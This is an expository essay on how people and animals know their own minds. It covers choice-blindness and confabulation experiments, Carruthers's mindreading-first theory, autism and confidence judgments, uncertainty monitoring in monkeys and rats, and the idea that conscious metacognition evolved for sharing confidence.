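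Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) discovered and named choice blindness. They showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. On three of these trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to hand over the rejected face instead. People noticed at the time on about 13 per cent of the swapped trials. Including those who said afterwards that they had suspected something raised the figure to no more than 26 per cent. Most people explained a choice they had not made. One participant said he had picked a woman partly because of her earrings, though the woman he had actually chosen wore none.

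These people were wrong about which face they had chosen a few seconds earlier, as well as about why. The mistake was about a past mental state, so poor memory could explain some of it. They may not have been wrong about their present preferences. In later work by the same group, people who had accepted a swapped face tended to choose it when they saw the pair again, so someone who says "I like her" while holding the wrong photograph may be right by then.

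Hall and colleagues came closer to testing beliefs in 2012. They asked 160 people how far they agreed with a series of moral statements, using a trick form that reversed the meaning of two statements after people had answered. When the participants went back over their answers, 69 per cent accepted at least one reversed position as their own, and many argued for it. They may have misread beliefs they still held, or they may have shown a different failing by making up a view on the spot when they had no firm one.

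Carruthers puts more weight on experiments in which students write essays for a position they oppose, such as higher tuition fees. Students who feel they chose to write the essay later say they are less opposed to the position than students who felt they had no choice. But if the experimenters first let the students deny responsibility for what they wrote, they report roughly the attitude they started with, which suggests that their opinion had not changed by the time anyone asked about it. On Carruthers's reading, the students whose first question was about their attitude felt bad about the essay, gave the answer that made them feel better, and believed what they heard themselves say. They would then be mistaken about a current attitude, which is what the critics of introspection need to show. This experiment comes closer than the others to challenging introspection directly, but a defender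 can answer that the question made the students reconsider, so that their attitude changed as they answered and the report was true.

### Autism and judgments of confidence

The mindreading-first account also predicts that whatever impairs people's ability to understand others will impair their knowledge of themselves. Autism is the obvious test, because autistic people on average find mindreading harder than other people do.

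In *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading*, Nicholson, Williams, Carruthers and colleagues (2021) tested 25 autistic children and adolescents and 25 others of similar age and IQ. On each trial, participants saw two patches and had three seconds to click on the lighter blue one or, in another version, the one with more pixels. They then answered the question "Are you confident?" A correct choice earned 30 points after a "yes" and 10 after a "no", and a wrong choice lost the same amounts. A separate gambling task, modelled on experiments with monkeys, used the same scoring, but participants bet by clicking on one of two shapes, and the instructions didn't mention confidence.

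They needed a score for self-knowledge that did not depend on eyesight. A standard measure called d′ describes how well someone can tell the two kinds of patch apart. A related measure, meta-d′, describes how well their confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones, on the same scale. The ratio of the two is called the M-ratio:

M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

A ratio of 1 means that someone's confidence reflects all the information that went into the choice. A lower ratio means that some of it got lost on the way. (The ratio can exceed 1, for example when people realise just after clicking that they have slipped.)

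The two groups were equally good at telling the patches apart. On the confidence question, the autistic group had an average M-ratio of 0.51, against 1.45 for the other group, but they did no worse on the gambling task. So they seemed to have trouble only when they had to judge their own confidence explicitly. The same team had already found this pattern in autistic adults with a different betting task (Nicholson, Williams and colleagues, 2019, *Relationships between implicit and explicit uncertainty monitoring and mindreading*).

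The link with mindreading was weaker. Confidence scores were modestly correlated (r = 0.24) with how well people described the intentions of two cartoon triangles, but not with how well they read feelings from photographs of eyes. The researchers note that reliably detecting a correlation of this size takes about 90 people, and they had 50. Not all studies of autism find a deficit. In *Putting Your Money Where Your Mouth is* (Carpenter, Williams and Nicholson, 2019), autistic adults bet on their own answers as accurately as other adults did, though they took longer. They may have found a slower way of reaching the same judgment, or betting may require less self-knowledge than reporting confidence.

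Even if autistic people reliably had trouble knowing their own minds, autism could be affecting two separate systems, one for self-knowledge and one for mindreading. Nicholson and colleagues also concede that a basic problem in self-knowledge could make mindreading harder, as in Goldman's theory, rather than the reverse. Goldman's theory does not require autistic people to know their own minds normally, though he had predicted that they would.

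### Occupying the mindreading system

If two tasks draw on the same mental resource, doing both at once should make people worse at one or both. In their second experiment, Nicholson and colleagues tried to keep the mindreading system busy in people without autism. They recruited 160 students and gave half of them the confidence task and half the gambling task. In each half, 40 students did the task alone and 40 did it while listening to actors speak short phrases and choosing which of two words described the speaker's state of mind. For example, a student might hear "That's not what I was told" and choose between "uneasy" and "provoked".

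Listening for states of mind made the students' confidence judgments worse but had no clear effect on their gambling. To check whether any distraction would have done the same, the researchers gave the confidence task to two more groups of 31, who also had to say whether the speaker was male or female. One group heard the original recordings. The other heard flat voices reading the words in reverse order, which left hardly any state of mind to interpret.

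| Second task | d′ | meta-d′ | Average M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.31 | 1.76 | 1.52 |
| Judging the speaker's state of mind | 1.27 | 1.13 | 0.02 |
| Judging the speaker's sex, original recordings | 1.23 | 1.14 | 1.02 |
| Judging the speaker's sex, words reversed | 1.16 | 1.43 | 1.73 |

Nicholson and colleagues base their conclusion on the last column, where the only significant drop is in the group that judged states of mind. But the M-ratio is unstable. Dividing by a d′ close to zero gives a huge positive or negative number, so a few people can shift the average a lot, and in this group the standard deviation was 3.98. The meta-d′ scores are steadier, and by that measure people who judged the speaker's sex from the original recordings did just as badly as those who judged states of mind. The researchers had considered beforehand that people might pick up a speaker's feelings automatically,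 whatever their task, which would explain the similarity. The simpler hypothesis that meaningful, expressive speech is distracting would also explain it. The researchers also acknowledge that choosing between new emotion words on every trial may be harder than repeatedly saying "male" or "female".

The experiment is good evidence that judging one's own confidence requires some resource that betting does not, but weaker evidence that the resource is mindreading. A better control task would be as difficult and as verbal as judging emotions but would concern things without minds. For example, participants could judge which of two machines is making a noise.

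### Schizophrenia, childhood and the brain

Some people with schizophrenia say that somebody else is putting thoughts into their heads or moving their limbs. Nichols and Stich, in *Reading One's Own Mind*, suggest that in certain cases of schizophrenia the mechanism for monitoring one's own mind has broken down while mindreading has survived. If so, the two abilities are separate. But a patient who complains of an inserted thought can usually say what the thought is, and is mistaken about whose it is. One explanation is that the brain normally predicts the sensory effects of its own actions, including inner speech, and that when the prediction fails, a person's own silent words seem to come from someone else. That would be a fault in the control of action, and it would leave open how people know what they believe or want. Many people with schizophrenia also have trouble with mindreading,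 which makes it harder to find cases where only self-monitoring is impaired.

Studies of children fit the idea that a single mechanism reads both our own minds and other people's, but they don't establish it. Henry Wellman and colleagues (2001) pooled 178 studies in which young children had to recognise false beliefs. The children were no better at recognising their own past mistakes than someone else's, and they improved at both with age in much the same way. However, a child who has just learned what is really in a sweets box, and is asked what she had thought was in it, has to report a belief she no longer holds. She could fail because she cannot reconstruct that belief, even if she knows what she believes now.

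Robbins (2009), in *Guilt by dissociation*, replied to Carruthers that it was "premature at best" to conclude that the two abilities always develop together and are always impaired together. Two of the studies he cites concern knowledge rather than false belief. Wimmer, Hogrefe and Perner (1988) found that many young children could say correctly whether they themselves knew what was in a box, yet denied that another child knew, even when that child had just looked inside. Kazak, Collis and Lewis (1997) found that autistic children too could be better at telling knowledge from guesswork in themselves than in others.

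Carruthers can explain this without introspection. A child asked "Do you know what's in the box?" can try to name the contents and say yes if a name comes to mind, without thinking about knowledge at all. This is plausible, but it makes the developmental evidence less useful to both sides. If children can answer questions about themselves by a shortcut, doing better on those questions doesn't show that they can introspect. Equal scores on questions about their own and other people's false beliefs also don't show that one mechanism handles both, because the shortcut gives the wrong answer about their own.

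Brain imaging has not settled the matter either. Anthony Vaccaro and Stephen Fleming (2018) combined 47 imaging studies of people judging their own memory, perception or decisions. The areas involved partly overlapped with those active when people think about other minds, notably in the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the middle of the forehead. Mindreading-first theorists expect this overlap, but so do Goldman and anyone who thinks that a single mechanism receives information about the self by an inner route. Each shared area also contains millions of neurons, and different ones may be involved in thinking about one's own mind and thinking about other minds.

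### How often people are right

Experiments on confabulation put people in situations where they are likely to misreport their thinking. Other studies have tested how well people report it when nobody is trying to mislead them. Nichols and Stich draw on studies in which people think aloud while solving problems, such as multiplying 36 by 24 in their heads. If the steps they describe would lead to the answer they reach, the description is probably accurate. In another study, people had to say whether two letters, such as R and P, were in alphabetical order. Afterwards they reported running through part of the alphabet, and the more letters they remembered running through, the longer they had taken to answer.

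Nichols and Stich argue that nobody could infer such detailed reports from their own behaviour and memories. They add that giving the mindreading system direct access to people's own mental states would not help, because the system would then have no need for a theory of mind. This is the earlier objection about the person sitting still, now with experimental support, and Carruthers can again appeal to inner speech and imagery. People who multiply in their heads or run through the alphabet are mostly reporting words and images, so the studies do not count against his theory.

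Carruthers's view would be harder to defend if people could report how much each consideration had counted in a decision, since no one hears or pictures a weight. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can do this in five studies, reported in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants chose between options that differed in several respects, as rental homes do, and then said how they thought they had chosen. The researchers used computational models to infer from the choices how each person had decided, and compared the result with that person's account.

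In the standard model of such choices, each option has a value, V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, where each x is a feature of the option, such as its rent or size, and each w is how much that feature matters to the person. The higher an option's value, the more likely the person is to choose it. A researcher who observes enough of a person's choices can estimate the weights without asking the person. But some people don't weigh every feature, such as a tenant who just takes the cheapest flat. Morris and colleagues designed their method to allow for such differences in strategy, because a tenant who truthfully says "I only looked at the rent" would seem mistaken to a researcher who assumed that everybody weighs everything.

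Morris and colleagues concluded that people often know how they made choices of this kind. Participants described their decision processes more accurately than informed observers did, which the researchers take as evidence of introspection. By contrast, in a 1977 experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, people judged a job applicant and said how much each fact about her had influenced them. Their answers closely matched the guesses of observers who knew only what the facts were, and both were mostly wrong.

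The two results are compatible. People may be good at knowing how much they cared about the things they considered, but poor at detecting influences they never considered. Someone comparing flats is looking at the rent and the floor area and may deliberately attend to one more than the other, but a shopper has no reason to consider the position of a pair of stockings.

At least one study of this kind found that people did poorly. In a student thesis, Farber (2026) had 471 people make 27 choices between foods that varied on nine attributes, and then rank the attributes by importance. Only 12.9 per cent ranked first the attribute that their choices implied mattered most to them, when random ranking would give about 11 per cent. But 27 choices are not many from which to estimate nine weights, and a person who cares almost equally about taste and price will count as mistaken if the estimate puts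 them in the wrong order. The low figure could come from poor self-knowledge, poor measurement or both.

The observers' disadvantage in the 2025 studies counts against the view that people explain themselves no better than a stranger would. It does not yet count against Carruthers's view, because he accepts that people have evidence about themselves that nobody else has. A tenant who silently said "too expensive" at one flat after another could infer that rent mattered a great deal to her. To find out whether she did infer this, researchers would have to give observers a record of her thoughts, perhaps by asking her to think aloud, and see whether their disadvantage disappeared.

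### Why confabulation cannot settle the question

An observation favours one theory over another only if it is more likely on the first. Carruthers expects confabulation because he thinks people always interpret themselves. The dual-method theorists Nichols, Stich and Goldman expect it too. On either theory, the split-brain patient had to guess because the patient's right hemisphere could not pass what it had read to the left, and the shoppers had to guess because they were explaining a cause, which introspection was never supposed to reveal.

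Finding more ways to make people confabulate would do little to show how often they do it in ordinary life, or whether they have another way of reading their own minds when they don't.

Carruthers has a better argument, based on how confabulation feels to the person doing it. If people had two ways of knowing their own minds, one direct and one by guesswork, they should sometimes be able to tell which they were using. Yet people who confabulate seem as sure of themselves as people who are right. In the choice-blindness experiment, the explanations people gave for swapped faces were about as detailed, emotional and certain as those they gave for faces they had really chosen. This is some evidence for a single method, but not strong evidence, because two methods could produce beliefs that feel the same. People often remember a fact but forget whether they read it or heard it from a friend,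 though reading and listening are different.

A decisive experiment would have to separate a person's attitudes from the sensory evidence for them. Some of the most relevant evidence so far comes from the psychologist Russell Hurlburt, who gives people a beeper that goes off at random and asks them to describe what was in their minds just before. In a study of 30 students that he and Christopher Heavey published in 2008, about a fifth of the sampled moments included a definite thought without words, images or any other symbols. For example, someone might be wondering whether a friend will come by car, without saying or picturing anything. If such reports are accurate, people know some of their thoughts without the evidence that Carruthers says they need. Carruthers replies that people infer these thoughts from their situation and what they were doing, so fast that they seem to find them already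 there. If so, an observer who knew the situation equally well should often be able to name the thought too.

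## The rival argument that self-monitoring evolved to control thought

Some animals that show little sign of understanding other minds still behave as if they can tell when they don't know something. A monkey that has forgotten a picture will turn down a memory test, and a rat that was unsure of a smell will stop waiting for its reward sooner. If this behaviour depends on self-knowledge, then self-knowledge probably didn't begin as the ability to read other minds, applied to oneself. According to the monitoring-first account, it began as a way of supervising one's own thinking.

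*Metacognition is prior* (Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues, 2009) traces the evolutionary reasoning back to William James, John Dewey and Edward Tolman. Animals often face situations where habit gives no clear answer. An animal that registers its own doubt can wait, look again or leave, instead of acting anyway and risking eating the wrong berry. It needs no companions to benefit from this, so selection could favour self-monitoring even in a solitary species.

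### Declining a hard question

Researchers usually measure people's confidence by asking how sure they are. Animals cannot answer, so comparative studies rely on behaviour (Loconsole, Schnell and colleagues, 2025, *Uncertainty monitoring in Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius)*). J. David Smith and colleagues (1995) began with a dolphin, which pressed one paddle for a tone of 2,100 hertz and another for any lower tone. A third paddle let it skip the trial. The dolphin used this paddle mostly for tones just below 2,100 hertz, which it often got wrong. It also slowed down and wavered between the paddles on these trials.

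Smith's group then taught rhesus macaques to classify a patch of dots on a screen as dense or sparse. A correct answer earned food and a wrong one led to a wait, but the monkeys could also choose an "uncertain" symbol that took them straight to the next trial. Most macaques chose it more often as the patches became harder to classify. According to *Uncertainty Monitoring by Young Children in a Computerized Task*, researchers have since used an "uncertain" response in tests of hearing, timing, memory and quantity.

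A sceptic could say that the monkeys had only learned to avoid medium-density patches, as they might learn to avoid a sour fruit. Memory tests are harder to explain this way, because a picture's appearance does not show whether a monkey remembers it. Discover's *Monkeys show they know what they know* describes an experiment in which two macaques saw a series of images, then a single image, and answered "there", "not there" or "don't know". Like people, the monkeys remembered the first and last images best and tended to answer "don't know" about those in the middle.

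Robert Hampton (2001) showed macaques a picture and, after a delay, let them choose on most trials whether to take a test or decline it. The test was to find the picture among four, and the monkeys had to choose before seeing it. A correct answer earned a peanut, and declining earned a less tasty pellet. On the remaining trials, they had to take the test. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* notes that the monkeys were more accurate on the tests they had chosen. If they had declined at random, they would have been equally accurate on both kinds of trial. They also declined more often after long delays and when Hampton had shown them no picture.

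*Transfer of Metacognitive Skills and Hint Seeking in Monkeys*, by Nate Kornell, Lisa Son and Herbert Terrace, describes macaques that bet on answers they had already given. The monkeys first learned to bet on perceptual judgments, such as which line was longest, and then applied the skill immediately to memory. After trying to pick out a picture they had seen earlier, they could take one token for certain or make a risky bet, which won three tokens if they had been right and lost three if they had been wrong. They took the risk more often when they had been right. A learned aversion to certain lines would not explain this, because it would not carry over to photographs. The monkeys also learned to request hints on unfamiliar problems.

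### When to opt out

Suppose that an animal gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer, nothing for a wrong answer and 0.7 for opting out. If its probability of being right is p, it can expect a reward of p from answering, so it should answer when p is above 0.7 and otherwise opt out. When it is 60 per cent sure, for example, answering is worth 0.6 on average, so opting out is better.

If half the trials are of each kind, an animal that always answers averages 0.75 per trial, and one that always opts out gets 0.7. An animal that chooses the better option on each trial averages 0.8. Selection could favour whatever produced this advantage.

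But an animal can make exactly these choices without any thought about its own mind. Lak, Costa and colleagues (2014), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence*, modelled a rat that smells a mixture of two odours, A and B, and has to judge which is stronger. Its senses supply a noisy reading, m, of the percentage of A. The rat chooses A if m is above 50 and B if m is below 50. The probability that it is right is

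C = ½ [1 + erf(|m − 50| / (σ√2))]

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and erf is the error function, a standard function that here converts the distance from 50 into a probability. The further the reading is from 50, the more likely the rat is to be right.

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

| Reading (% of A) | Probability that "A" is right | Best choice |
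|---|---|---|
| 52.5 | 60% | Opt out |
| 55.2 | 70% | Either |
| 62.8 | 90% | Answer "A" |

So the rat does best if it answers "A" for readings above 55.2, answers "B" for readings below 44.8, and opts out in between. This rule concerns only smells, and the rat could learn the two cut-offs from its rewards without calculating C or having a concept of being sure.

The rule works less well if the rat's sense of smell becomes less reliable. If a blocked nose doubled the noise, a reading of 55.2 would be right only about 60 per cent of the time, and the rat would need a reading above 60.5 to be 70 per cent sure. A rat that kept its old cut-offs would therefore answer too often. It would do better if it tracked how reliable its nose was, and it would then come closer to knowing something about itself. The most telling experiments would therefore change an animal's reliability without changing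 anything it could perceive in the world, and leave it no time to learn new cut-offs.

### Confidence signals in rats

Adam Kepecs, Zachary Mainen and colleagues (2008) looked for signs of confidence in rats' brains during this task. They recorded from neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain area just above the eyes. Medical Xpress' *Study shows that laboratory rats calculate confidence to make decisions* (2008) reported that neurons there fired much more vigorously when the mixture was hard to judge. In a second version of the task, the reward took longer to arrive, and the rats could give up waiting and start a new trial. They were more likely to give up after a hard choice. Kepecs concluded that estimating confidence in a choice is no more complex for the brain than making it.

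Lak and colleagues later measured how long each of ten rats would wait for water after making a choice. Water arrived between half a second and eight seconds after a correct choice, except on a few trials when the researchers withheld it so they could time the full wait. After correct choices, the rats waited longer when the mixture was easy than when it was hard, but after wrong choices they waited longer when it was hard.

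The model explains this reversal. A rat gets an easy mixture wrong only when noise pushes its reading to the wrong side of 50, and the reading then usually lands close to 50, where the evidence is weak. A rat that responded only to the difficulty of the mixture would wait equally long whether it had been right or wrong. So the rats' waiting reflected what they had sensed on that trial, which an observer could not tell from the mixture alone. This is privileged access in a minimal sense, though any animal with noisy senses has it.

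When the researchers temporarily silenced the orbitofrontal cortex, the rats chose as accurately as before, but their waiting times tracked their confidence less well. Masset, Ott and colleagues found in *Behavior- and Modality-General Representation of Confidence in Orbitofrontal Cortex* that single neurons there signalled confidence in the same way for smells and sounds. The rat's brain therefore does more than sort smells into three groups, because it also makes an estimate that is separable from the choice and applies to both senses. But the estimate could mean "my choice was probably right" or "water will probably come out here", and the second is a belief about the world.

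### Risk and curiosity

Carruthers and Williams favour the second kind of reading for animals in general. They accept that monkeys make flexible decisions, and they don't dismiss the animals' behaviour as conditioning. But they object that one process can control another without representing it, as attention does when it controls what an animal perceives.

On their view, a monkey that faces a difficult patch of dots imagines choosing "dense", then "sparse", then the opt-out symbol, and responds emotionally to the outcome it expects from each. Either answer seems likely to bring a boring wait, so opting out feels better. The monkey's uncertainty affects its choice, but the monkey doesn't have to represent that uncertainty. People who do the same task say they opted out because they felt unsure, but people often misidentify the causes of their behaviour, as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did.

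Carruthers and Williams explain Hampton's result in a similar way. A monkey that still remembers the picture expects to succeed and takes the test, while one that has forgotten it expects to fail and takes the pellet. The memory, or its absence, must affect the monkey's choice, but the monkey does not need a belief about its memory. Hampton (2019) disagrees and thinks some metacognition in monkeys appears to rely on introspection of private mental states.

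Animals also look for information they lack, and testing this can require less training than opt-out tests do. According to *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*, animals typically need many hundreds of trials before they opt out strategically, which gives them plenty of time to learn a rule about the task. Alexandra Rosati and Laurie Santos (2016) avoided this problem in *Spontaneous Metacognition in Rhesus Monkeys* by giving each of 120 monkeys a single trial. A person appeared to hide food in an apparatus made of one or two tubes. Monkeys that had seen where the food went tended to search the right place, while those whose view had been blocked tended to peer in from a central position where they could check both tubes.

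Carruthers and Williams attribute this behaviour to curiosity, which they regard as a feeling directed at a question about the world, such as where the food is. A gap in an animal's knowledge can trigger this feeling even if the animal doesn't represent the gap. Pigeons will give up some of their food to find out sooner whether any is coming, and few researchers take this as a sign of self-knowledge. Ten-month-old babies seem to be investigating a toy when they bang it on a surface after apparently seeing it pass through a wall, or drop it after apparently seeing it float.

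*Peek a boo! Information seeking about food and functionality in capuchin monkeys* (2025) proposes a stricter criterion. An animal may know what it doesn't know if it searches only when it lacks information, and in a way that suits the particular information it lacks. However, an animal motivated by a question would also meet this criterion, because "where is the food?" and "does this tool work?" call for different searches.

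Some direct evidence from humans supports Carruthers and Williams. If the monkeys' task measured even a primitive kind of metacognition that feeds into explicit judgments, people who did well on it should also tend to judge their own confidence well. Nicholson and colleagues tested adults with and without autism in 2019 and found a correlation of nearly zero between the two in both groups. This counts against a common source, but noisy scores on one or both tasks could also produce a correlation close to zero.

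### The case for a second-order process

Couchman and colleagues conceded that first-order strategies could explain some of the early animal results, but accused Carruthers of concentrating on old experiments. In a 2006 study, Smith's group gave monkeys feedback only after every four trials, and grouped the rewards and penalties so that the monkeys couldn't tell which answer had earned which. The monkeys still declined the trials that were hard for them, so it is hard to argue that they had learned to avoid particular stimuli from the results of earlier trials. This is less of a problem for the risk account, since a monkey can expect to fail at a hard trial without remembering a penalty for that exact stimulus.

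A comparison between species seemed to offer better evidence. If the uncertain response were only a label for medium-density patches, as in the three-way rule for smells, any animal that could learn three categories should be able to use it. Michael Beran and colleagues gave capuchin monkeys two versions of the task. The capuchins easily used a third response that meant "medium density" and earned a reward, but they almost never used one that let them avoid the trial. Pigeons also failed to use an uncertain response reliably.

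Carruthers suggested that capuchins might care less about risk than macaques. Guessing between two answers earns food half the time. Beran's group later made capuchins choose among six items, so that guessing succeeded less than 20 per cent of the time, and the animals began to opt out sensibly. This result is stronger evidence for Carruthers's explanation because he offered it before the experiment. But the result doesn't show that the capuchins lacked self-monitoring, because an animal would also have more reason to monitor itself when guessing usually fails.

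Couchman and colleagues also argue that Carruthers's own theory includes metacognition. In 2008 he proposed that some animals have a gatekeeping mechanism, which holds back action when two competing plans are almost equally strong and prompts a search for more information. Couchman and colleagues reply that this mechanism is second-order by any reasonable definition, because it assesses the outputs of other mental processes. Carruthers and Williams's distinction between controlling a process and representing it only partly answers this argument. On many theories of representation, a signal is about whatever it has the function of tracking. If a mechanism evolved to detect conflict between an animal's plans, its signal would be about those plans, even if the animal had no concept of a plan.

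As a last objection, they ask how the first animal that could read minds could have attributed "wants a cookie" to another if it had no idea that it had ever wanted anything itself. This assumes that a creature can form the concept of wanting only by noticing its own wants. Selection could instead have supplied the concept because having it helped animals predict behaviour. Monitoring one's own uncertainty would not supply the concept, because a monkey that could tell it had forgotten a picture would still have no concept of desire to apply to other monkeys.

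Couchman and colleagues add that no known species reads minds without also showing metacognition. That fits their account only if declining a hard trial counts as metacognition, which is the point in dispute.

### Predicting one's own performance

*Brain activity, disruption and connectivity comparisons identify origins of human metacognition* (Miyamoto, D'Ambrogio and colleagues, 2026) reports a more demanding test, of whether macaques could predict how well they would do at a task before attempting it. Four monkeys saw two displays of moving dots and chose one. They would then have to indicate which way most of its dots were moving. In one display the direction was sometimes hard to see, but a correct answer always earned juice. In the other the direction was obvious, but a correct answer earned juice only some of the time, and the number of dots showed how likely that was. To choose well,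 a monkey had to compare its chance of judging the first display correctly with the chance of juice that the experimenters had set for the second.

The researchers rotated the chosen display by 90 degrees before the monkey answered, so the monkey could not work out the answer while choosing. All four monkeys chose the harder display more often when it was the better option. The monkeys were less sensitive than human participants to their own chances of success, and one responded properly to those chances only when the displays were fairly easy.

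A monkey could do much of this by learning how often each kind of display had earned it juice. But the monkeys did better on a hard display when they had picked it over a good alternative than when the alternative was poor, so their choices seem to have reflected their chances of success on that trial. They may have been monitoring their own alertness. They may also have seen the motion more clearly in some displays than in others of the same nominal difficulty, which would again be a fact about the display.

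Miyamoto and colleagues then used ultrasound to disrupt area 45a, a small part of the prefrontal cortex. The monkeys became reluctant to choose the harder display, even when it was the better option, but they judged the motion as accurately as before. As in the rats, assessing the task and doing it depended on partly different brain areas. In humans, a nearby area is active when people predict their own performance, and people use a similar mechanism to predict the performance of others who are no more able than they are. This fits Goldman's idea that people use themselves as models for others, but a mindreading-first theorist would also expect a shared mechanism.

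### Metacognition without metarepresentation

The philosopher Joëlle Proust accepts that animals can monitor their thinking without representing thoughts as thoughts, but still counts this monitoring as metacognition. On Proust's account, mental activity produces cues about how well it is going. For example, a memory that comes back quickly and clearly is more likely to be correct than one that comes back slowly and in fragments. These cues produce feelings of confidence or doubt, which guide what the animal does next. An animal can use such a feeling to evaluate its attempt to remember without having the concept of memory.

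This account rightly relies on information about the animal's thinking, such as how quickly an answer came, rather than information about the screen, such as the density of dots. But it is difficult to decide which cues should count. In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty*, Allritz, McEwen and Call (2021) found that three chimpanzees wavered more with their hands when a choice was harder, although they nearly always chose correctly. A chimpanzee might use its own wavering or muscle tension as a sign of doubt. But Crystal and Foote argue that merely detecting an internal physiological state, such as hunger, is not metacognition. Tension caused by a difficult choice seems to fall somewhere between hunger and a judgment about one's own thinking.

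Carruthers moved somewhat closer to Proust's view when he accepted that animals respond to signals of mental effort and failed memory searches. The two still disagree about confidence, but they agree that some self-monitoring does not depend on mindreading.

People also rely on indirect cues to judge their own learning. The psychologist Asher Koriat argued in 1997 that they infer the strength of a memory from evidence such as fluency, the ease with which they take in or recall the material, rather than inspecting it directly. Ease is often a good guide, but Aaron Benjamin, Robert Bjork and Bennett Schwartz (1998) found a case in which it misled people. They asked general-knowledge questions and had people predict whether they would later be able to recall having given each answer. People expected to recall the answers that had come to mind quickly, but they actually recalled more of those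 that had taken longer to find.

Koriat, Bjork and colleagues (2004) found that people predicted they would remember about as much whether they expected a test immediately or a week later. People know that memories fade, but material feels equally easy to learn whenever the test will be. When the researchers asked each person about several delays, predictions fell as the delay grew. People then seemed to rely on their general knowledge of forgetting instead of how easy the material felt.

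Both sides can use these results, Carruthers because people are interpreting evidence and Proust because that evidence comes from their own mental activity. In a later experiment, Koriat and Rakefet Ackerman (2010) compared how people judged their own learning with how they judged somebody else's. When people study at their own pace, they tend to expect to remember the items they spent least time on. They applied this rule to another person only if they had already judged their own learning. If one mindreading system produced both kinds of judgment from the same principles, the order should not have mattered so much. Carruthers could reply that people feel how hard an item is when they study it themselves, which gives them evidence they lack about others. Even so, the experiment suggests that people can learn something about other minds by monitoring their own.

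### Infants and young children

Louise Goupil and colleagues (2016) found that 20-month-old children could seek help selectively. The children had to remember which of two boxes contained a toy, and some had learned that they could ask a parent for help by looking at them. These children asked more often when they hadn't been able to see where the toy went, and made fewer mistakes than children who had not learned to ask. This is good evidence that uncertainty guides what toddlers do, but the meaning of their behaviour is as disputed as that of the monkeys' behaviour. The study also can't show that monitoring comes before mindreading, because a child who turns to a parent may already understand that the parent knows something.

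Three-year-olds have traditionally done badly when researchers asked them to say what they knew or how sure they were. Proust (2019) recounts that developmental psychologists concluded that children could not access their mental states until they could represent them as mental states, at around five. Proust takes the animal experiments as evidence against that conclusion. *Three‐year‐old Children Make Explicit Metacognitive Judgments* (2026) reports that even three-year-olds can make such judgments explicitly if researchers ask in a suitable way, so part of the apparent delay came from the questions. Even so, children act on uncertainty from infancy, before they can report it.

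### What monitoring could explain

The monitoring-first account is most convincing for a narrow range of self-knowledge, such as knowing how sure one is, whether one has forgotten something and how hard one is working. Signals of confidence, forgetting and effort are useful to a solitary animal, and rats and monkeys have at least rudimentary forms of them. The account explains much less about how people know that they resent a neighbour or intend to ring their sister, because these signals do not indicate whom someone resents or what they intend to do.

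Monitoring and mindreading could therefore both have contributed to human self-knowledge. Monitoring could supply a feeling of doubt, and mindreading could supply the concept needed to think "I'm not sure". On this view, the feeling evolved for controlling thought, while the ability to describe it came from social life. This would explain why people can sensibly opt out of a task but still be poor at reporting their confidence.

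Neither contribution would give people much knowledge of how their minds work. A rat's confidence signal affects how long the rat waits, but it does not distinguish a faint smell from a blocked nose or carry information about how the brain combined the evidence. Similarly, people who feel sure that they will remember an answer usually don't know that the feeling arose because the answer came to mind quickly.

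## Whether language and culture taught people to describe their own minds

A rat that doubts its choice gives up waiting for a reward sooner, but it cannot tell another rat how sure it was. Several theories trace much of human self-knowledge to people's ability to tell each other such things. On these theories, people came to describe their own minds because they had to pool what they had seen, teach one another and justify themselves. The theories differ on how much of this ability is genetic and how much each generation learns from the last.

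### Skinner on nerves and speech

The B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 52* (2024) quotes the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's argument that people are probably not observing their brains when they introspect. The important parts of the brain have no sensory nerves, so a surgeon can cut into them without an anaesthetic. Natural selection would not have favoured such nerves before people could speak, and speech came very late. Skinner thought people instead observe the early stages of their own behaviour. A man about to ring his sister, for example, might notice himself starting to say her name. This is close to Carruthers's view that people interpret their own silent words and imagined movements.

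Skinner was right about the nerves, but one part of the brain can send information to another without them. The neurons that signal a rat's confidence do this. So selection can favour some internal reporting before speech. Skinner's argument works better for descriptions, since an animal that cannot speak has much less use for an account of its own state that could be put into words.

### Sharing confidence

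*Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition* (Shea, Boldt and colleagues, 2014) argues that conscious monitoring, which people can report, is useful even if unconscious monitoring already works well, because it lets two people work together. When someone judges the length of a line, the average activity of a group of neurons can represent the length, and the spread of that activity carries information about how reliable the estimate is. Automatic learning can use the spread to weight the estimate, but only within one brain, so people who act together have to tell each other in words how reliable their estimates are.

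A simple model gives an idea of the benefit. Two hunters must decide whether a rabbit went left or right, and each is right 75 per cent of the time. If they say only "left" or "right", and toss a coin when they disagree, they are still right 75 per cent of the time. Suppose each instead reports his impression divided by his own noise, with left negative and right positive, and they follow the sign of the total. Their chance of being right is then

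P = Φ[(s₁ + s₂) / √2]

where s is the strength of the evidence divided by a hunter's noise, and Φ is the function that converts such a score into a probability under a normal distribution. For two equally good hunters, P is 83 per cent. Badly matched partners do worse. A hunter who is right 84 per cent of the time alone drops to 80 per cent by sharing decisions in this way with one who is right 58 per cent of the time.

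Experiments that Shea and colleagues cite found that pairs make better perceptual decisions when they tell each other how confident they are. Frith (2012) adds, in *The role of metacognition in human social interactions*, that people become more accurate by discussing what they perceive, even when nobody tells them who was right.

Shea and colleagues also make the bolder claim that conscious metacognition evolved for this kind of cooperation, and that people came to use it to manage their own thinking only later, as a side effect. This reverses the monitoring-first account for conscious metacognition, but not for the unconscious kind found in rats and monkeys. It also differs from the mindreading-first account, because the hunter represents how well he himself can see the rabbit, not what his companion believes about it.

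Shea and colleagues admit that their evidence for the evolutionary claim is limited, but propose a good test. An animal with conscious metacognition should be able to learn a reversed rule, under which bets are rewarded after choices it is unsure of and not after choices it is sure of. A monkey that learned this rule would count against their claim that only humans have conscious metacognition.

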